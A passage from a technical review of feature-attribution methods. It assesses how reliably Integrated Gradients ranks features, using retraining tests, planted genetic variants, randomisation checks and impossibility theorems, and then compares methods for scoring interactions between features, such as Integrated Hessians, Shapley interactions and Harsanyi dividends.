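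On three large image datasets, removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest reduced accuracy no more than removing random pixels. Two other methods, which use the mean square or the variance of gradients across noisy copies of each image, did much better than random.

This result is weaker evidence against the rankings than it seems, because the retrained network may not use the same features as the original. Suppose a table lists temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a network uses only the Celsius column. A correct ranking for that network puts Celsius first. If an analyst removes that column and retrains, the new network can use Fahrenheit and lose no accuracy, so the test would count a correct ranking as wrong. Hooker and colleagues' test is better suited to finding features that carry information the other features don't provide.

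The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. For example, removing exactly the pixels that make up a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole. A retrained network can learn to recognise the hole, which makes a method that locates the bird accurately look worse than it is.

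The test also takes a lot of compute, because it requires training a new network for each ranking and each fraction of removed features. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, rejected it for this reason, as their networks had more than half a million input features. They planted features with known effects instead.

### Finding features that are known to matter

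Reynolds and Pan trained networks to predict people's height from their DNA, using data on about 300,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Each feature is a genetic variant, and its value is the number of copies a person carries of the rarer version: 0, 1 or 2. They added 400 artificial variants whose relationship to height they controlled:

- 100 were additive, so each copy had a similar effect.
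- 100 were dominant, so one copy had the full effect.
- 100 were recessive, so only two copies had an effect.
- 100 formed 50 interacting pairs, whose members had almost no individual relationship to height.

After training, all the variants were ranked by their average absolute score across about 33,000 people. The table shows the share of each group that reached the top 1% (5,530 variants). SmoothGrad averages the scores over copies of the input with random noise added. The last column shows the results of a standard genetic test that checks each variant separately for a linear relationship with height.

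| Type of variant | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | Plain gradient | Linear test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dominant | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Recessive | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Interacting | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

All the methods found every additive variant, but Integrated Gradients missed most of the dominant ones, which the plain gradient found. Reynolds and Pan credit SmoothGrad's improvement to reduced noise in the gradients, but the choice of baseline may explain it better. Their baseline was the most common genotype, and only 10% to 14% of people carried each dominant variant. Everyone else had the baseline value, so their scores were exactly zero and pulled down the variant's average. SmoothGrad's added noise moves those people away from the baseline, and the plain gradient doesn't use a baseline.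 Repeating the test with a different baseline would help separate the two explanations.

The ranking placed a fifth of the interacting variants in the top 1%, 20 times as many as chance would. The top 10% contained only 34% of them. An attribution method can find a planted feature only if the network's prediction depends on it. The network may never have learned the effects of the missing variants, so their low ranks do not necessarily show a failure of Integrated Gradients.

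Reynolds and Pan estimated how many useless variants reach the top by training another network on the real variants and an equal number of decoys. They made the decoys by shuffling genotypes among people, which broke any connection with height. If useless real variants score about as well as decoys, about as many of them should be near the top. For Integrated Gradients, about 2,200 of the top 11,703 features were decoys, which gives an estimated precision of 77%, compared with 85% for SmoothGrad and 92% for the plain gradient. In the top 10%, precision was much lower, at 37%, 47% and 51% respectively.

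These figures probably make all the methods look better than they are. People often inherit neighbouring variants together, so a variant with no effect on height can still help predict height. Such a variant would tend to outrank the decoys and would count as a success in the estimate.

Xie and Al-Moubayed ran a similar test on latents by editing sentences. In 100 pairs, they either deleted a sentence's only sentiment word or added a short clause such as "it was" followed by a sentiment word. They checked whether the scores distinguished latents that changed from randomly chosen ones. They report one result for Integrated Gradients, SHAP and Gradient × Input, since the three are identical for a linear probe. A latent that changed outscored one that didn't about 79% of the time for additions, but only 51% for deletions, where chance is 50%.

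The deletions did affect GPT-2, whose preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many latents, each by too little to detect. Whatever the cause, a low score is poor evidence that a latent did not contribute to the change.

Physical systems with known equations offer another kind of ground truth. Higgs and colleagues calculated what the attributions should be from the equations of the Lorenz system, without using their network. The network's forecasts explained 99.99% of the variation in the test data, yet its attributions could differ most from the calculated ones where its forecasts were best. A network can forecast accurately while responding to its inputs differently from the real system, and a method that correctly describes the network will then disagree with the physics. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that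 a ranking of features will match the real system.

### Retraining and small changes to the input

Two networks with the same design and training data can rank features differently if they start from different random weights. *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (Ucar and Hajiramezanali, 2022) addresses this by averaging the parameters of several small networks, each trained from a different starting point to learn which columns of a table matter. The averaged network sometimes predicted less well than the individual ones, but it recovered the true feature importance more consistently.

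Reynolds and Pan measured the same problem at a larger scale by training ten networks on the genetic data. For each variant, they divided the standard deviation of its score across the ten networks by its average score. For Integrated Gradients, the median was 0.46, so a typical variant's score varied by almost half its average. SmoothGrad lowered this to 0.43, and the plain gradient had a median of 0.38. The median for Integrated Gradients was lower, about 0.33, when the networks had two hidden layers instead of three.

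This measure doesn't directly measure how much the ranking changed. If every score in one network doubled, the variation would rise but the order would stay the same. The choice of measure can also reverse the comparison between methods. In a supplementary table, Reynolds and Pan describe the plain gradient as the least stable method, apparently because they report absolute variation, which tends to be greater for methods with larger scores. Comparing the top 1% of features from each network would be a more useful test of the ranking.

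This instability matters little for explaining one deployed model, which requires only that model's ranking. Other networks may rank features differently because they actually use different features. To learn about genes, however, an analyst should train several networks and look for variants that rank highly in most of them.

Rankings can also change when the network stays the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou made barely visible changes to images. The predicted class stayed the same, but the set of highest-ranked pixels changed greatly, including under Integrated Gradients.

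They searched for changes that would disrupt the ranking, so their results describe a worst case. Random changes of the same size did less damage. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) traced the problem to the shape of the network's output surface. Where the surface curves sharply, a tiny step can change the gradient a lot, and smoothing the network's kinks makes the explanations harder to manipulate. This fits the proof by Lundstrom and colleagues that Integrated Gradients scores change at a limited rate if the network's gradient does. A ranking that changes under small random noise should still worry an analyst, because real measurements contain such noise.

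### Would an untrained network give the same ranking?

A ranking should change if someone erases what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. Some methods' heatmaps barely changed, so they could not have depended much on what the network had learned. The Integrated Gradients heatmaps still looked like the original picture after randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained fairly similar.

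Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that the similarity arose because the analysis ignored the signs of the scores and included pixels that had the baseline value, which score zero in any network. When they kept the signs and left out those pixels, the scores from the trained and random networks were uncorrelated.

The reply defends the signed scores, but many analysts rank all features by the absolute size of their scores. Under a black baseline, bright pixels tend to rank above dark ones in both trained and untrained networks, because they are further from the baseline. An analyst can check how much this matters by randomizing the network's weights and ranking the features again. If many of the same features reach the top k, their rank depends more on the input and the baseline than on what the network learned. Low overlap is only a minimum requirement, since a completely random ranking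 would also produce it.

### What the scores cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their results cover every attribution method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. They proved that, for some functions, an analyst using the scores can do no better than guessing when asked how the model behaves near an input, such as whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the output.

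The argument starts with functions that have no interactions, F = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. Linearity means that each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Completeness then fixes that score:

score of feature i = fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x'ᵢ)

The score depends on the function's value at only two points, the input and the baseline. The function can have any slope near the input and still have the same values at those points. In these three examples, x goes from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1:

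| Function | Score | Change in output if x rises from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | +0.1 |
| 3x up to x = ½, then 2 − x | 1 | −0.1 |
| 4x(1 − x) | 0 | −0.44 |

The first two functions have the same score but respond in opposite directions. If a model summed the three functions, each applied to a different feature, the third feature would rank last even though the output is most sensitive to it.

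Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of how often the analyst detects a behaviour when it is present and how often the analyst rules it out when it is absent. With a coin flip, these two rates add up to 1. In the worst case, no rule based on the scores can achieve a larger sum.

The theorem assumes that the model could be any of a wide range of functions, including ones that behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks are flexible enough to meet this condition. An analyst who knows more about the function can infer more from the scores. If the function is linear, for instance, dividing a feature's score by its change from the baseline gives its exact slope. The theorem doesn't show how often the scores mislead in trained networks, which may rarely resemble the worst case.

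Without interactions, a feature's score is exactly the change in output from resetting it to its baseline value, so the ranking correctly orders features by that change. With interactions, the ranking can get this order wrong. In the min(x₁, x₂) example, one feature scored zero although resetting it removed the whole output. Whether or not features interact, the ranking is an unreliable guide to the effects of small changes around the input.

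The theorem doesn't apply to methods that give up completeness or linearity, but such methods are not necessarily accurate. Guided Integrated Gradients is not linear, and it did worse than the standard method when Myana and colleagues deleted its top-ranked pixels. Arora, Acharya and colleagues point out that Matryoshka attribution is neither complete nor linear, but that its more important advantage is directly optimising the result the analyst wants.

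Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly. For example, an analyst can slightly increase a feature and run the model again to see whether the output rises. This takes about one extra run per feature, which is easy for a table with 20 columns. For the genetic networks, it would take more than half a million runs per person, while Integrated Gradients scores every variant with a few dozen or a few hundred gradient computations.

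## How are interactions between features computed?

Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1.5 for both F = 3x₁x₂ and F = 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, so telling these functions apart requires a score for the pair of features. Integrated Hessians, proposed by Janizek and colleagues, computes this score by applying Integrated Gradients to its own output. Most other methods switch features between their baseline and input values and compare the outputs. The methods can disagree widely about the same pair, and some need far more computation than others.

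### Applying Integrated Gradients twice

A feature's Integrated Gradients score depends on the input, so it is itself a function, φᵢ(x). We can attribute that function to the features in turn, which gives feature j's contribution to the score of feature i. This contribution is the interaction score Γᵢⱼ. For two different features, the derivation has four steps:

1. Start with φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂xᵢ dα.
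2. Find the slope of φᵢ with respect to xⱼ. When xⱼ moves slightly, the point at fraction α of the path moves only α times as far, so the integral gains a factor of α and a second derivative, ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.
3. Average this slope along the line from the baseline to the input, with β as the fraction of the way along. At β, feature i has covered only β of its distance, which adds a factor of β.
4. Multiply by feature j's change from baseline.

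The result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)(xⱼ − x'ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²F(x' + αβ(x − x'))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

The second derivative measures how fast the slope for one feature changes as the other feature changes. If two features do not interact, this derivative is zero everywhere, and so is Γᵢⱼ. The method is named after the Hessian, the full table of second derivatives.

The self term Γᵢᵢ has an extra part, because the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ also changes when xᵢ does:

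Γᵢᵢ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα dβ + (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)² × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²F/∂xᵢ² dα dβ

Both derivatives apply at the point x' + αβ(x − x').

The scores form a square table with one row and one column per feature. The table is symmetric (Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ) because the order of differentiation does not matter for a smooth function. By completeness, row i adds up to φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x'), which is feature i's Integrated Gradients score because φᵢ is zero at the baseline. The Integrated Gradients scores add up to F(x) − F(x'), so the whole table does too.

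For F = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the table is:

| | x₁ | x₂ | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| x₂ | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |

The mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere, and αβ averages ½ × ½, so Γ₁₂ is ¼. The first part of x₁'s self term averages the slope, which equals x₂, or αβ at each point, so it is also ¼. The second part is zero because the function has no curvature in x₁ alone. Each row adds up to ½, the Integrated Gradients score, and the four entries add up to 1, the change in output.

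All four entries in the pairwise table are 0.75 for 3x₁x₂, while for 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ the self terms are 1.5 and the others are zero. The table therefore distinguishes two functions that have identical attributions. It also gives a nonzero score to the pair of features in "exclusive or", even though both features have zero attribution.

The interaction between features i and j appears twice in the table, as Γᵢⱼ and Γⱼᵢ. Some papers, including *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023), report the sum, so their scores for a pair are twice as large.

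### What the self term contains

Janizek and colleagues interpret the self term as a feature's main effect, meaning the effect left after subtracting its interactions with all other features. The table for x₁x₂ shows a problem with this interpretation, because the self terms include half of a pure interaction. Changing x₁ alone does not change the output, yet its self term is ¼.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the general rule that if the exponents in a product add up to K, Γᵢⱼ receives a share equal to feature i's exponent times feature j's exponent, divided by K². For x₁²x₂, this gives 4/9 to Γ₁₁, 1/9 to Γ₂₂, and 2/9 each to Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁. They consider it a flaw that the rule assigns part of a two-feature interaction to single features.

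The corrected version first measures single-feature and two-feature effects directly, by switching features from baseline to input, and then uses Integrated Hessians only to divide effects that involve three or more features. For x₁x₂, it assigns the full 1 to the pair and 0 to each self term. An analyst who only wants to know what a feature does alone can use just the first step, setting that feature to its input value, leaving the rest at baseline, and measuring the change in output.

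### Points, baselines and cost

Software approximates the double integral with a sum. Janizek and colleagues found that about 50 points were enough for most problems and that none needed more than 300. As with Integrated Gradients, users can check the sum of the scores against F(x) − F(x').

The two fractions matter only through their product, u = αβ, so the double integral for a pair reduces to a single one:

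Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)(xⱼ − x'ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ (−u ln u) × ∂²F(x' + u(x − x'))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ du

The weight −u ln u peaks at u ≈ 0.37, so curvature about a third of the way from the baseline to the input counts most. The weight is zero at both ends of the path, so curvature at the input itself does not count. A simpler method uses only the Hessian at the input, but it detects no interactions where the network has saturated.

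Most of the computation goes into the second derivatives. Janizek and colleagues estimate that this takes about kd² passes through the network for k points and d features. Standard software can compute a whole row of the Hessian with one extra backward pass, which brings the number of passes closer to kd.

The choice of baseline also matters here. If a feature equals its baseline value, its row and column in the interaction matrix are zero. Expected Hessians, like expected gradients, averages over many baselines instead of relying on one. Janizek and colleagues compared four baseline choices on simulated data with multiplicative interactions. Baselines drawn from the training data identified the strongest interactions best, followed by random baselines drawn from each feature's range. Both did better than either single baseline.

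### Why ReLU networks need smoothing

A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function. Within each piece the slopes are constant, so the second derivatives are zero. All of the curvature is at the kinks where the pieces meet, and a sum over separate points almost never includes a point on a kink.

For example, F = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 0 when either feature is on alone and 1 when both are on. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both slopes are 0 for the first half and 1 for the second. Using only the second derivatives away from the kink gives the wrong table:

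| Calculation | Γ₁₂ | Γ₁₁ | Sum of all four entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second derivatives treated as zero | 0 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Kink included | 0.17 | 0.33 | 1 |

The first calculation shows no interaction between two features that affect the output only in combination. It also leaves more than two-thirds of the output unexplained, so the completeness check would reveal the error.

Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing every ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve:

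SoftPlus(z) = (1/c) × log(1 + e^(cz))

A larger c makes the curve follow ReLU more closely. The replacement takes place after training, so the network needs no retraining. Networks with smooth components don't need the replacement. For example, the language model DistilBERT uses a smooth function called GELU.

Smoothing spreads each kink's curvature over a short stretch of the path. In the example above, the stretch covers about 18% of the path when c = 10 and about 2% when c = 100. With 50 evenly spaced points, about nine fall in the first stretch and only one in the second. Sharper curves therefore need more points. Janizek and colleagues proved that, for a network with one layer, the required number grows at most in proportion to c². In randomly initialised networks with five and ten layers, adding points also reduced the error faster when c was smaller.

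The drawback of a small c is that the smoothed network differs slightly from the original. Janizek and colleagues rely on a proof by Dombrowski and colleagues that smoothing changes outputs and first-order attributions very little. That proof does not cover interaction scores, which depend directly on the curvature that smoothing creates. *H-Sets* reports that SoftPlus produced noisy interaction patterns in image classifiers, and uses a different smooth curve. Repeating the calculation with two values of c shows whether the strongest pairs depend on the smoothing.

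### The original tests

The first tests of Integrated Hessians, in 2020 and 2021, used small networks. To compare speed, Janizek and colleagues scored every pair of features for 1,000 inputs in a five-layer network with 5, 50 or 500 features. They noted in their preprint that Integrated Hessians was slower than existing methods when there were few features. With many features, it was faster than several of them because graphics processors can compute second derivatives in parallel. The main competing method, which is based on Shapley values, could not finish the 500-feature case, which would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours even with rough sampling.

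One test of accuracy used simulated data with 10 independent features. Each label was a weighted sum of 20 pairwise interactions, drawn at random from the 45 possible pairs. The five versions of the task defined an interaction as the two features' product, their minimum, their maximum, the cosine of their sum, or the hyperbolic tangent of their sum. The trained network explained more than 99% of the variation in the labels.

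They then adapted the remove-and-retrain test. Removing both features of a pair would also remove their individual effects. In x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃x₄, for example, removing x₁ and x₂ increases the error most, although only x₃ and x₄ interact. They therefore left the features unchanged, multiplied the chosen interaction in the label by random noise, and retrained the network. A method that picks the strongest interactions first should make the error rise fastest.

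Integrated Hessians beat every method that needs less computation on all five versions and matched two methods based on Shapley values that need much more. This is good evidence that Integrated Hessians can rank pairs of features when a network has learned their interactions well. Retraining adds little to the test because no network can predict the added noise. The error mostly reflects the weights of the chosen interactions. The data also had no correlated features and no interactions among three or more features.

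A larger example used 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells responded to pairs of drugs. The network's most important feature was the presence of the drug venetoclax, but its attribution varied widely between samples. Integrated Hessians traced some of this variation to a strong negative interaction with another drug, artemisinin, and separate data on the two drugs supported the finding.

### Three or more features

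A pairwise table can hide larger interactions, much as single scores hide pairwise ones. For x₁x₂x₃, with all three features going from 0 to 1, every entry in the table is 1/9. The function

(4/9)(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − (1/9)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

has exactly the same table, although it has no three-way interaction.

Butler and colleagues extend the method by treating attribution as an operation that turns one function into another. Applying it once gives a score for each feature, applying it twice gives the pairwise scores of Integrated Hessians, and applying it three times gives a score for every combination of three features. Summing the third-order scores over one feature position gives the pairwise scores, just as summing a row of the pairwise table gives a feature's Integrated Gradients score.

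They tested this on 500 noisy samples from a known function of eight features, each between 0 and 1:

F = 3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈

They fitted a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, and used 100 points per integral. The second- and third-order scores both had the pattern that the function implies, and the third-order scores identified the two three-way products. The Hessian formula gave approximately the same second-order scores as applying the operation twice.

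The experiment confirms the theory in an easy case, with a smooth model and few features. Eight features have 512 third-order scores (120 without duplicates), and a thousand features would have a billion. The scores also become harder to interpret. The function x₁x₂x₃ is a pure three-way interaction, but only 6 of its 27 third-order scores involve all three features, so those 6 receive only 22% of the interaction. The rest goes to combinations that repeat a feature, such as a₁₁₂ and a₁₂₂. Butler and colleagues admit that the difference between these two is not intuitive and suggest merging them for display.

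### Switching pairs on and off

The most direct measure of a pairwise interaction uses four outputs:

F(both on) − F(only i on) − F(only j on) + F(neither on)

The interaction between two features is the network's output with both on, minus its output with only the first on, minus its output with only the second on, plus its output with both off. A feature is "on" when it has its input value and "off" when it has its baseline value. The interaction is zero if the two separate effects add up to the joint effect. For x₁x₂, with inputs of 1 and baselines of 0, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which is the whole change in output. The calculation needs no derivatives, so it works on ReLU networks without smoothing. Pairs share the single-feature and baseline outputs, so scoring all 4,950 pairs of 100 features takes 5,051 calls to the network instead of four per pair.

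The four-term difference for two features can depend on the values of the other features. In x₁x₂x₃, the difference for x₁ and x₂ is 0 if x₃ is off and 1 if x₃ is on. Several methods handle this problem differently.

The Shapley interaction index averages the difference over every set S of other features that could be on. With n features, the weight of each set is |S|! × (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!, where |S| is the number of features in S. In x₁x₂x₃ the two cases have equal weight, so the index is ½. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives an equivalent formula that resembles Integrated Hessians. The formula switches each feature on independently with probability t, takes the mixed second derivative of the expected output, and averages the result over t from 0 to 1.

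The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy completeness, but a variant called Shapley-Taylor does, because it divides each larger interaction equally among the pairs it contains. For example, each pair in x₁x₂x₃ gets 1/3. Calculating either score exactly takes a lot of computation. With 20 features, the Shapley interaction index for one pair covers 262,144 sets of other features. Researchers therefore approximate such scores. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) does this for interactions of any order by analysing a simpler stand-in for the original model.

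*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduced Archipelago, which uses only two cases, one with all the other features on and one with all of them off. In each case, its detection step divides the four-term difference by the two features' changes from baseline and squares the result, then averages the two squares. This takes about d² calls to the network for d features, but squaring removes the interaction's sign. The method can also miss interactions that appear only when some of the other features are on and some are off, which Tsang and colleagues assume are rare.

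The table compares the scores for x₁ and x₂ in three functions. The baseline is zero, and every feature has an input value of 1 except in the last function, where the input is (1, 3). The Integrated Hessians row uses 2Γ₁₂.

| Method | x₁x₂ | x₁x₂x₃ | min(x₁, x₂) | Cost for all pairs of d features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | ½ | 2/9 | 0 | One Hessian per point |
| Four-term difference, others off | 1 | 0 | 1 | About d²/2 calls |
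| Four-term difference, others on | 1 | 1 | 1 | About d²/2 calls |
| Shapley interaction index | 1 | ½ | 1 | Up to 2ᵈ calls |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | Up to 2ᵈ calls |
| Archipelago detection | 1 | ½ | 1/9 | About d² calls |

Integrated Hessians gives the two features in min(x₁, x₂) an interaction score of zero, which is a serious failure. As with Integrated Gradients, this happens because the straight line never crosses the kink at x₁ = x₂, where the smaller feature changes. Smoothing gives the pair a small score, which disappears as the smooth curve approaches ReLU. When there are only a few dozen features, an analyst can use the four-term difference to check pairs that Integrated Hessians scores near zero, since this takes little computation.

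### Interaction or contribution?

The sign of an interaction can look wrong when the model's output is saturated. Janizek and colleagues found that the negative adjectives in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" interacted positively with one another in DistilBERT. The model was already 99.81% confident that "a bad movie" was negative, and the other three adjectives raised its confidence only to 99.84%.

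Tsang and colleagues object that a positive interaction score for "bad" and "awful" is a poor explanation, because the words are negative together. Their method, Archipelago, merges overlapping pairs into groups, switches on one whole group at a time, and scores it by how much the output changes from the baseline. Janizek and colleagues reply that this measures a group's total contribution, not the interaction between its features.

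Suppose a model outputs −1 if one or both of two words are present and 0 otherwise. Each word alone contributes −1, so adding their effects gives −2. The pair's total contribution is only −1, so the interaction is +1, which corrects the double counting. Both the total and the interaction are correct, but only the interaction shows that the words are redundant.

### Scoring every subset

Harsanyi dividends, named after the economist John Harsanyi, extend the four-term difference to sets of any size. For a set S, the dividend is

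I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) × v(L), summed over every subset L of S

where v(L) is the output with only the features in L switched on. The dividend is the part of the output that appears only when the whole set is present. In x₁x₂x₃, the set of all three features gets 1 and every smaller set gets 0. Adding up the dividends of all the sets contained in L gives back v(L) exactly, so the dividends describe the network's response to every combination of features.

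This is an AND interaction because it takes effect only when every feature in the set is present. Describing redundant features with AND interactions alone is clumsy. The two-word model above needs three effects: −1 for each word and +1 for the pair. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, add OR interactions, which take effect when at least one feature in the set is present. A single OR interaction of −1 describes the whole two-word model.

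Li and Zhang combine the two kinds by splitting each output into an AND part and an OR part. They search for the split that minimizes the sum of the interactions' absolute values, which tends to leave a few strong interactions and many near zero. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) applies the same procedure to the words of a prompt.

The method requires the output for all 2ⁿ combinations of n features, which is 1,024 for 10 features and about a million for 20. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that a small number of strong interactions dominate the predictions of language models, and cites a proof that this happens under certain conditions, such as the absence of very large interactions. A short list of strong interactions is easier to read, but finding it with this method still requires evaluating every combination, so analysts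 can apply the method only to a small set of features.

*H-Sets* combines derivatives and dividends to work with whole images. It uses the Hessian at the input to find pairs of pixels that interact, merges them into larger sets, and then scores each set by sampling its subsets. This takes much less computation than covering every subset of pixels, but an interaction that doesn't show up in the Hessian at the input is never scored.

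### Connections between layers

Some research on the inside of networks uses "interaction" differently, to mean the strength of a connection between a feature in one layer and a feature in a later layer. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) measure this strength with Integrated Gradients. Like Fillingham and colleagues, they take the root mean square of the scores over a dataset.

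They look for coordinates for each layer in which few of these connections are strong, so that the network is easier to take apart. They test the coordinates by deleting the weakest connections until performance suffers. Compared with a standard choice, their coordinates gave sparser connections in an image classifier, but in two language models the connections remained fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret.

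SCALAR, the benchmark by Fillingham and colleagues, applies a similar test to the latents of sparse autoencoders. It removes connections in order of their scores and measures how far the model's predictions shift. An autoencoder design that reuses latents from earlier layers scored about 60% better than a standard design after adjustment for the number of possible connections. The new design has more possible connections, and without the adjustment, it scored worse in some layers.

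Two features can both have strong connections to a later unit, in this sense, without having a joint effect on it. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), a unit that computes h = x₁ + x₂ has a connection score of 1 with each feature, and so does a unit that computes h = 2x₁x₂. To test for a joint effect, an analyst can treat h as the output and compute the features' four-term difference, which is 0 for the sum and 2 for the product.

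## Why rank features first, and how is it done in practice?

Ranking features first can cut the number of pairs to examine by a factor of several hundred. This works only if the features in the strongest interactions also score highly on their own, an assumption close to what statisticians call heredity. Tests on two models that process language partly support this assumption. In practice, researchers often use a ranking loosely, to choose one feature to investigate or to make a shortlist for further tests.

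### The cost of examining every combination

A model with 1,000 features has 499,500 feature pairs, while the top 50 features form only 1,225. The reduction is greater for groups of three or more features.

| Features | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | about 1 million |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 166 million | about 10³⁰¹ |

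A method that scores every subset of features, such as Harsanyi dividends, would take about 17 minutes for 20 features, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40 at 1,000 model outputs a second. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* avoids this by picking ten meaningful words at random from each prompt. A random choice doesn't favour words with high individual scores, but it misses most pairs. If a prompt had 40 meaningful words, a given pair would be included only about 6% of the time.

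For pairwise scores, the saving depends on the method. With the four-term difference, scoring all pairs of 1,000 features takes about 500,000 calls to the network, while scoring all pairs of the top 50 takes 1,276.

Ranking first saves less computation with Integrated Hessians, because one backward pass already computes a whole row of the Hessian. With 50 points along the path, the full table for all 1,000 features takes about 50,000 passes, and the rows for the top 50 take 2,500. Those rows also contain the top features' interactions with the 950 lower-ranked features, so an analyst can examine 48,725 pairs instead of 1,225 without any more backward passes.

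Examining fewer pairs also produces fewer false alarms. If noise gives one in a thousand non-interacting pairs a high score, testing all pairs in the full set of features yields about 500 false alarms, while testing only pairs among the top 50 yields about one. Fan, Kong and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Pursuit with Feature Screening and Selection*, argue that screening individual features can work better than screening pairs directly, partly because noise accumulates over so many pairs.

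### The two-stage procedure

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the output, the baseline and the units to score, such as whole words instead of embedding dimensions.
2. Calculate an Integrated Gradients score for every feature.
3. If the analysis covers many inputs, combine the scores, for example by averaging their absolute values.
4. Keep the top k features, or all those above a threshold.
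5. Calculate the interactions among the features that remain.
6. Report k, the lowest score kept, and the share of the total absolute score that belonged to the dropped features.

For example, suppose F = 3x₁x₂ + 2x₃ + 0.5x₄x₅ and every feature goes from 0 to 1. The scores are 1.5, 1.5, 2, 0.25 and 0.25, so k = 3 keeps x₁, x₂ and x₃. Among these, the four-term difference is 3 for the pair x₁ and x₂ and zero for the other two pairs. The dropped features had 9% of the total absolute score, and the analysis missed their interaction of 0.5. The missed interactions can be large even when the dropped share is small, because two features in an "exclusive or" can interact strongly and add nothing to the total.

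The budget for the second stage often determines k. Doubling k roughly quadruples the number of pairs, and a budget of 10,000 pairs allows a k of 141. It is safer to keep too many features than too few, because the second stage can show that a feature doesn't interact but can't recover one that the first stage dropped. Fan and colleagues accept some unimportant pairs after their own screening step for the same reason.

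Analysts must also decide whether to select features separately for each input. This can keep a feature that matters for only a few inputs, but a pair of features may then be examined for some inputs and not others. Averages over the inputs should not count the unexamined cases as zero.

The dropped features still need values in the second stage. In the function x₁x₂x₃, resetting a dropped x₃ to its baseline would erase the interaction between x₁ and x₂. Leaving dropped features at their input values keeps the analysis closer to the prediction being explained.

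An analyst can get the self terms of Integrated Hessians wrong by starting from a feature's attribution and subtracting only its interactions with the kept features. The result then also includes its interactions with the dropped features. For 3x₁x₂, dropping x₂ would make the self term of x₁ appear to be 1.5 instead of 0.75. Calculating the self term from its own formula avoids this error.

### Why both stages should use the same output and baseline

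Using different outputs in the two stages means ranking features for one function and looking for interactions in another. Suppose a model's logit is 2x₁ + 2x₂, which has no interaction. The probability is 0.5 with both features off, 0.88 with either one on and 0.98 with both on, so its four-term difference is −0.28. Similarly, a feature that raises the logits for "cat" and "dog" equally may rank highly for either class, but it has no effect on the difference between the two logits.

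If the two stages use different baselines, the ranking can drop features that the second stage needs. In the two-pixel example, (1 − x₁)x₂, the dark pixel scores zero with a black baseline, so a ranking might drop it. With a grey baseline, the two pixels have an interaction of 0.25. If both stages use the black baseline, dropping the dark pixel loses nothing, because its interactions are also zero.

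### Heredity

The idea of heredity comes from regression models that include both individual effects and products of features. Fan and colleagues describe two versions. Strong heredity allows an interaction only if both features also have important individual effects, and weak heredity allows it only if at least one of them does. The model Y = 2X₁ + X₂ + 3X₁X₂ satisfies strong heredity. Removing X₂'s individual effect leaves Y = 2X₁ + 3X₁X₂, which satisfies only weak heredity. The model Y = 3X₁X₂ satisfies neither.

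An analyst who examines only pairs within the top k relies on something like strong heredity, because both features must rank highly. Examining every pair that includes at least one top feature relies on weak heredity. Fan and colleagues consider heredity natural in many applications but easy to violate, and cite studies of interactions between genes that have no individual effects.

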